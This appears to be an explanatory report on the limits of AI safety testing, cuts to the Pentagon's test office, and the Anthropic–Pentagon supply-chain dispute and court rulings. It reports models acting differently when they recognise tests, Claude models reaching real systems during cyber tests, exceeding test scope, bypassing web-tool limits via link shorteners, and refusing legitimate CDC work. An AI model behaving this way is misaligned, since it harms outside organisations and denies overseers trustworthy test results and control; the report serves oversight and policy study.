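Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a safety test comes down to whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. Someone therefore has to decide what the right thing is. That is simple when the model has to identify a ship in a picture, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether a plan to protect merchant ships is good. If an expert needs ten minutes to grade each plan, 3,000 trials will take 500 hours. Another model can grade them faster, but it may miss the same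 things as the model it is grading. Anthropic also concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built.

Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. A model that makes a serious mistake in 0.1 percent of its steps will look nearly perfect when tested on single steps, but it will make at least one such mistake in about 18 percent of 200-step tasks.

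Small changes in wording can matter too. In the Taiwan wargame, for example, the president's priorities made GPT-3.5 more aggressive. If an order has six phrases and a staff officer might write each one in four ways, there are 4,096 possible versions, and testers will see only a few of them.

Updates also make testing harder because, strictly speaking, each one resets the count of clean trials to zero. Results from the previous version are still useful if little has changed, but the customer often can't tell how much has. If a supplier releases a new version every six weeks and testers need four weeks to examine it, they will have results for the current version only a third of the time. The Pentagon can avoid this by keeping a fixed version on a closed network, but its model will gradually fall behind those of its rivals.

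### Models that recognize a test

Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may behave differently once it recognizes a test, so testers cannot assume that its behavior in trials will match its behavior in use.

In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of safety tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes these tests, which put it in extreme situations where it might, for example, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations of this kind.

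The set also contained only three scenarios, each in many similar versions. Even if the model had recognized none of them, a cautious reader might count them as three trials. Three trials without a failure leave an upper bound of about 63 percent on the failure rate.

According to Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, an effect the company described as moderate. A post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts,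 compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

The 43 percent figure does not measure how often the model was deceptive. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. It may have behaved better because it suspected a test, or more recklessly because it thought nothing was at stake.

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the rule of three sets the upper bound on its failure rate too low. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. If it completes 300 trials without a failure, only 60 of them provide evidence about its ordinary behavior, so the upper bound rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. Testers can't make this correction unless they know how many tests the model recognized, and its output may not show that.

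### Unintended actions in 2026

A model can also take harmful actions in the real world when its testers have told it that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

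Anthropic's search for these cases shows how easily a developer can miss one. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch that the scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

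The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, found similar behavior in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

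The model behaved this way in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, and the true rate under those conditions is probably between about 11 and 35 percent. A government tester would almost certainly find a problem that common in a few dozen runs. But if the true rate had been one in 1,000, the institute would have had only a 4 percent chance of seeing the behavior in its 43 runs.

Less serious cases turned up in everyday work as well as in tests. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of case. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. The company judged the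 impact minimal in the cases it had found. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations. The change protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. Military testers face the same tradeoff when they decide whether to connect a system to live networks.

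None of these cases involved a military operation, and the Pentagon has since moved most of its classified work to other companies' models. But the cases are still relevant to any customer who relies on a developer's assurances. Anthropic employs specialists in this work and could read its own records, yet it did not notice one incident for about seven months.

### The Pentagon's test office

The military services test their own weapons, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks their work. Congress created this office in 1983 because the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the congressional armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress wanted a tester that did not answer to the people buying the weapons, so it made the office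 legally independent and had it report to both the secretary of defense and Congress.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* quotes him as saying that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

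The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted the office's authorized civilian positions before and after the order. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures, to which the totals are added here:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
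| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Other accounts differ on the office's earlier size. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) and the letter to Hegseth both give 126 authorized civilian positions, while a defense official told Defense News that 82 civilians worked there. The three sources that give a new size all put it at 30. According to the GAO table, the office has since recovered to about half its former size.

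The office also oversees fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the workload rose from about three programs per civilian position to almost four.

Staff told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs in areas they did not know well. They lost access to test data for about two months after the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract, and they have less space for handling classified information. The reorganization also closed the directorate that covered emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. Military Times reports that the auditors identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem.

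These losses may hurt the testing of AI more than the testing of older technology. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, says "you can't just grab" the contractors who helped with tests "off the street." The article adds that the need for such experts will grow as weapons use more AI and complex software.

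The office may never review some new systems. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast acquisition path called the middle tier. The office's staff worry that the services could choose this path to avoid the realistic tests the law requires for major programs.

### The office that promotes AI and checks it

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office both promotes AI and oversees its responsible use. On its website, the office says its mission is to accelerate AI adoption and promises to take "calculated risks." It once reported to the deputy secretary, which the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes as a sign of the priority the department gave to its work. In August 2025, the Pentagon made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead.

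GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of October 14, 2026, examines how the Pentagon's AI oversight office promotes what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, its approach to keeping systems safe and trustworthy. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for this work, but only three were filled in February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. By then, the Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI. The three employees are supposed to provide the guidance but don't have to inspect every use, since the services and agencies do most of the work.

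The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four parts of the Pentagon told auditors that they had problems during this gap that the council could have helped with. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for Responsible AI were incomplete. The Pentagon accepted both of the audit's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but its AI office said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it restructures.

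The auditors also asked ten military services and agencies about one use of AI each. Four knew of no requirements for their system that matched the department's own principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps reported that the tools for this work were unavailable on classified networks. The Air Force complained that suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms. Ten cases can't represent all 378, but these two problems probably affect many others.

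The Pentagon has not yet worked out which AI workers it needs, so more money would not quickly solve its staffing problem. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more funds to finish. GAO had received no further information by September 2025.

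### What Congress can see

Congress has no laboratory of its own to test models, so it depends on auditors and on what the Pentagon chooses to report. The auditors are independent but slow. Their work on Responsible AI lasted from September 2024 to October 2026, longer than many language models stay in service. They examined whether offices had staff, rules and meetings, but did not test the systems themselves. Their finding that three of ten positions were filled is evidence about the Pentagon's capacity to check AI, but only weak evidence about whether any particular system works.

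The operational test office used to publish some of the missing detail in an annual report on major weapons, which reporters read and members of Congress could cite without revealing secrets. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of these reports from the office's website. The letter to Hegseth notes that when such a report is classified or restricted, the law also requires an unclassified version. It listed 26 questions and set a deadline of August 26. Five days after the deadline, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending the public reports. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says it has archived the old ones.

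Congress gave the test office 60 days to explain how the cuts in its reorganization affected its work, but the office had still not done so by May 2026.

Secrecy limits what lawmakers can do with the information they get. Members of Congress may see classified material because of their office, but their aides need security clearances, and the law lets the secretary confine some details of the most secret programs to the leaders of the defense committees. A senator may therefore have to judge a test report without help from an aide who could explain it. There seems to be no public count of congressional staff with both a high clearance and experience in testing AI. The number is probably small, since companies pay such people far more than Congress does.

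Even a small congressional committee staff could ask how many trials the testers ran, how many of those trials resembled the expected war, and what changed in the last update. If the program office can't answer, the committee can withhold money. Congress can also require the government to keep the test results. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones, which would let Congress learn from one contract before it funds the next.

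### The case for testing, staged release and monitoring

Armies use complex weapons even though engineers have never proved one safe by testing alone. People who think current methods are enough rely on a combination of tests that catch common failures before release, trials with a few users while the damage would still be small, and monitoring that catches rarer failures as use spreads.

Releasing a system in stages partly answers the objection that tests don't resemble use, because the trials are real work. If 20 units each use a program 50 times a week, they produce 3,000 trials in three weeks. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent for work of that kind. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, giving access only to certain customers. It also published its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, along with examples of misaligned actions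 it had seen.

Monitoring can also stop some actions before they cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside reviewers can check the developer's reasoning. METR independently reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Upstox quotes Anthropic's view that, despite test awareness, better tests, tools for examining a model's internal workings and trial deployments still let the company find the important problems in Opus 4.6.

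In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon bring testers in earlier, test repeatedly as a weapon develops, and keep asking users what they think. This approach would suit AI because software changes throughout its life. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. According to the Office of Senator Warren, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

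In November 2025, Hegseth offered a different defense of moving faster: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait years for a thoroughly tested system have to fight with whatever they already have, so a secretary may reasonably accept an imperfect weapon. But he needs to know roughly how imperfect it is, and the cuts to the test office make that harder to find out.

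### Where the case is weakest

Three weeks of planning exercises without problems provide little evidence of how a program will perform when the enemy is jamming communications and setting up decoys. War also doesn't allow for a gradual rollout, since every headquarters may start using the same software in new conditions on the first day of a campaign.

Monitoring works best for failures that leave a trace. A program can detect that a model has opened a forbidden connection, but a poor ranking of targets looks much like a good one. If software wrongly puts a small coastal battery in 75th place, nobody gets an alert. To find such errors, someone would have to check a random sample of rankings by hand.

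When a model runs on a closed military network, its developer may see none of the transcripts, so the government has to review them. Anthropic's second search began with 481 million transcripts, and a first program narrowed these down but still left 9.2 million for Claude to examine. The Pentagon could automate its search in the same way, but it would need people who can tell when the automated reviewer is missing things.

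These objections matter more for some systems than for others. Enough testing could support a fairly precise claim about the reliability of a program that identifies ships, because there are plenty of realistic pictures to test it on and a clear right answer. Staged release and monitoring are probably enough for a language model that summarizes documents for officers who have time to check them. But no public method could justify a claim that a language model ranking targets at the start of a war fails less than once in 10,000 uses.

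### Evidence that would settle it

The Pentagon could measure how well its tests predict behavior by having testers record the failure rate they expect before each system enters service. Suppose they predict one failure in 1,000 uses and the system then runs 10,000 times. If reviewers find about 10 failures, the prediction was accurate, but if they find 100, the failure rate was ten times higher than predicted. The reviewers would have to examine randomly chosen outputs, including ones that nobody had complained about. After 20 or 30 systems, civilians would know which kinds of test to trust.

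To measure test awareness, researchers could give a model the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one copied from real work. They could also suppress the model's internal signs of awareness and see whether its behavior changes. If the model behaved the same way in every version, critics would have much less reason to doubt its other test results. If it behaved worse whenever it treated the task as real, even a long run of passed tests would be little evidence of how it would behave in real use.

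The test office's capacity is just as easy to measure. An outside team could plant 20 flaws in copies of a military system and ask the office to find them with its present staff, budget and secure workspace. If it found 18, Hegseth could fairly claim that the old office had been too large. If it found six, Congress would have a strong argument for restoring the lost positions. The Pentagon could publish the score, but it would have to keep the exact flaws secret.

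## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the court rulings

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its last two limits on the military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts reviewed these actions and reached opposite results. They disagreed partly over how far a customer can rely on a model that someone else trains and keeps replacing, a problem that testers also face.

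The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California. She based most of her chronology on facts that neither side disputed.

### Claude at the Pentagon before the dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, including in military operations, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms.

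A Pentagon security agency investigated Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, officials approved Claude for the highest cloud security level for unclassified work. The following month, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Nobody at the Pentagon recorded a supply chain concern about the company before March 2, 2026.

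### "Any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

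On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the demand into a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. One subsection was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." After that, Michael could not give Anthropic its two exceptions without departing from the secretary's policy.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each prohibition. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI can do things lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A more capable model would probably weaken the first reason and strengthen the second.

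Amodei wrote to Michael on January 15 that the company had based its proposals on its knowledge of its models and was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in operations. Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values." Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

### The ultimatum and the orders

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and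 cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

These threats are hard to reconcile. The government uses the Defense Production Act to obtain products it considers essential to national security, and a supply chain designation to keep out products it considers dangerous. Lin later treated the contradiction as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage. The government could answer that a product may be so useful that depending on an unwilling supplier is itself dangerous, but the natural remedy would then be to find a second supplier.

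Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions," but that his company could not in good conscience give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to make the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for payroll.

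Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued the same day, repeated that the company supported every lawful national security use except the two it had named. The air campaign against Iran began the following morning, and American planners used Claude in it.

Michael wrote the formal justification afterward, in a four-page memorandum on Monday, March 2, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He said the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party." By his account, the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, taken the dispute to the press and questioned how the military had used Claude.

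Hegseth signed the designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A few days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after the break with Anthropic. It accepted language allowing the use of its models for "all lawful purposes," but its published account of the deal listed red lines against mass domestic surveillance and against using its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it would enforce these limits by running the models in the cloud, keeping control of its safety software and involving staff with security clearances.

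OpenAI's wording on weapons was narrower than Anthropic's. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy and was due to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, so it can change the limit without asking OpenAI. After criticism, OpenAI said it and the Pentagon had added a clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

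Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater" in an internal memo to employees that The Information published, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Anthropic's contract was restrictive, but the litigation later established that the company had no way to reach a model once it was running. OpenAI, whose contract was permissive, said it kept more technical control. If the Pentagon's main fear had been a supplier tampering with a model during a war, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. Its choice makes better sense if it mainly wanted suppliers to accept that the government decides which lawful uses to allow.

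### Two statutes

The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that each law authorizes a different designation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Defense legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
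| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Feared conduct** | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Similar acts, but with the broader verb "manipulate" |
| **Court** | Federal district court, here in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit only |
| **Outcome** | Judge Lin canceled the designation on August 27 | The court upheld the exclusion on September 25, by 2 votes to 1 |

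Section 3252 grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a global technology industry left the military open to counterfeit parts and malicious code. Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe the threat under the law as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." The law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems, but not bar it from other agencies or order contractors to stop dealing with it altogether. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no basis in statute.

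Section 3252 also contains a clause that can prevent courts from reviewing a designation when the government limits what it discloses. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this clause, each sufficient on its own. The government then filed its whole record on the public docket, which weakened any claim it could make to secrecy.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. The administration then removed the label and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to court filings described in AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On August 27, Lin issued a final ruling without a trial, as a judge may when the important facts are not in dispute.

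Her central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows it would have done the same thing anyway.

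The evidence of motive came mostly from officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level rose as it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin pointed out that the same two limits had applied for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. She also inferred that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have protected Anthropic, because the government had argued in court that the company might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract.

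Part of this reasoning is open to challenge. Hegseth's January memorandum had changed the Pentagon's requirements, so limits that were acceptable in 2025 would have broken its policy in 2026 even if Amodei had never given an interview. That change would explain ending a contract, but it does much less to explain a government-wide ban that covered agencies unconnected to war, or an order to thousands of private companies.

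By summer the government had abandoned most of its original case. It no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. That left "trust" as the only ground specific to Anthropic. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms. Section 3252 is about covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its position openly.

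She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps Congress required. By law, he had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and tell congressional committees which ones he had considered. He sent the committees six identical letters that mentioned no alternatives. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. These failures matter for civilian control beyond this case because Congress relies on the letters to learn whether a secretary is using the power as it intended.

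Lin did reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked authority to issue the order. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), writing for a law firm, note that she entered final judgment and canceled the designation. A further order permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the measures.

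### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said Anthropic's model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

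In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages. The majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the 2018 act covers.

The argument depends on the word "manipulate." The majority read the act to cover anyone who might shape how a product is built or works in a way that withholds a function from the customer. Anthropic decides through training what Claude will do, so if it trains a version to decline some lawful military task, it withholds a function from the Pentagon. The majority accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions," but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

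Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had wrongly claimed urgency to skip the advance notice the act requires. The majority held that any such error was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider, so the judges saw no sign that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. Lin had reasoned differently about the § 3252 designation, finding that an early exchange could have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of the technology before he wrote his memorandum.

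The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term that officials considered essential, and not for that advocacy. Michael's memorandum gives some support to both courts, because in it he complains about the contract terms and about the press. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion, while Lin was also judging the president's order and Hegseth's public ban, where the angry language is much more prominent.

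That difference, together with the different wording of the laws, explains much of the split. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252. A week after Lin's ruling, the government had already told the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions," according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

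### What was in the contract and what was in the model

The two courts largely agreed on the facts but drew different conclusions from them. The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

Claude Gov keeps only some of this. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block anything or change what the model does. The two prohibitions were contract terms. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to sift the messages of millions of Americans, Anthropic would not have seen the prompts. The model might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic could not have intervened, and it could have complained of a breach only if it found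 out.

Lin therefore treated the limits as promises that the Pentagon was free to reject before signing. The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to how Anthropic trains its models. A company that believes strongly in two prohibitions might train its next model to follow them, and the Pentagon could then be unable to use the model for those purposes even if the contract allowed them.

### Whether Anthropic could see or change a model in use

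The undisputed evidence on this point favored Anthropic. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot view prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself. Any change requires Anthropic to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

The government's account shifted as this became clear. In a declaration on March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was telling the court that real-time access was not its "true concern." Lin took the change as a sign that officials had looked for reasons only after making their decision.

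The D.C. Circuit majority thought future versions of Claude were enough. It wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This is a fair point, since a frozen copy of Claude would be safe from tampering but soon out of date.

Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a change. Tests would probably catch a new model that refused all work on autonomous weapons, but they are much less likely to catch rare failures. If a new version failed on one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind, a test of 300 such requests would show no failure about 74 percent of the time. The majority's worry therefore has some technical basis, but it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and every other supplier whose models the Pentagon cannot fully inspect.

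The two courts disagreed about what a secretary needs before acting on such a doubt. Lin wanted some concrete reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its product. The majority let Hegseth act because Anthropic could limit the product and had shown that it wanted limits.

### What the earlier incidents showed

The government pointed to a few episodes as evidence of how Anthropic might behave. In one, in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, whose safeguards are stricter than Claude Gov's. The episode helps the government's case because it shows that a model can refuse legitimate government work without anyone intending it. But when Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the agency and its partners and fixed it.

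Michael relied more heavily on a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a military software contractor. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

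Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Michael named no step that Anthropic had taken to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Anthropic suggested to the D.C. Circuit that the episode was a misunderstanding, but the majority upheld a decision based partly on that episode. A supplier's question is very weak evidence of planned sabotage, and a secretary who punishes questions will hear fewer of them and fewer warnings that a model is unsuited to a task.

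The best evidence for Hegseth's complaint about a veto is Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought an approval role. The offer would have given the Pentagon more freedom than its existing contract, which allowed no exceptions. But an officer who had to call Anthropic during an operation would depend on the company's consent, and it is easy to see why the Pentagon disliked the idea.

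### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. She read "manipulate" together with the verbs around it in the 2018 act, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." Lawyers often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it, and these all describe hostile conduct. She concluded that the act requires intentionally subversive and deceptive behavior and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case, reverses her position by stating that she argued Anthropic did fall within the act's definition.

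Henderson's reading better explains why Congress mentioned sabotage and malice. If any deliberate shaping of a product counts as manipulation, Congress hardly needed to mention them, since every saboteur also manipulates. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018 where the older law has "adversary" and "subvert," and that such changes in wording usually reflect a change in meaning. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson and criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

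Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Every company that sells a language model trains it to decline some requests, so under the majority's reading a secretary could probably find a covered risk in any of them. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

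### Appeals, and what remains of Claude in the military

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that the full court should resolve the conflict with Lin's ruling.

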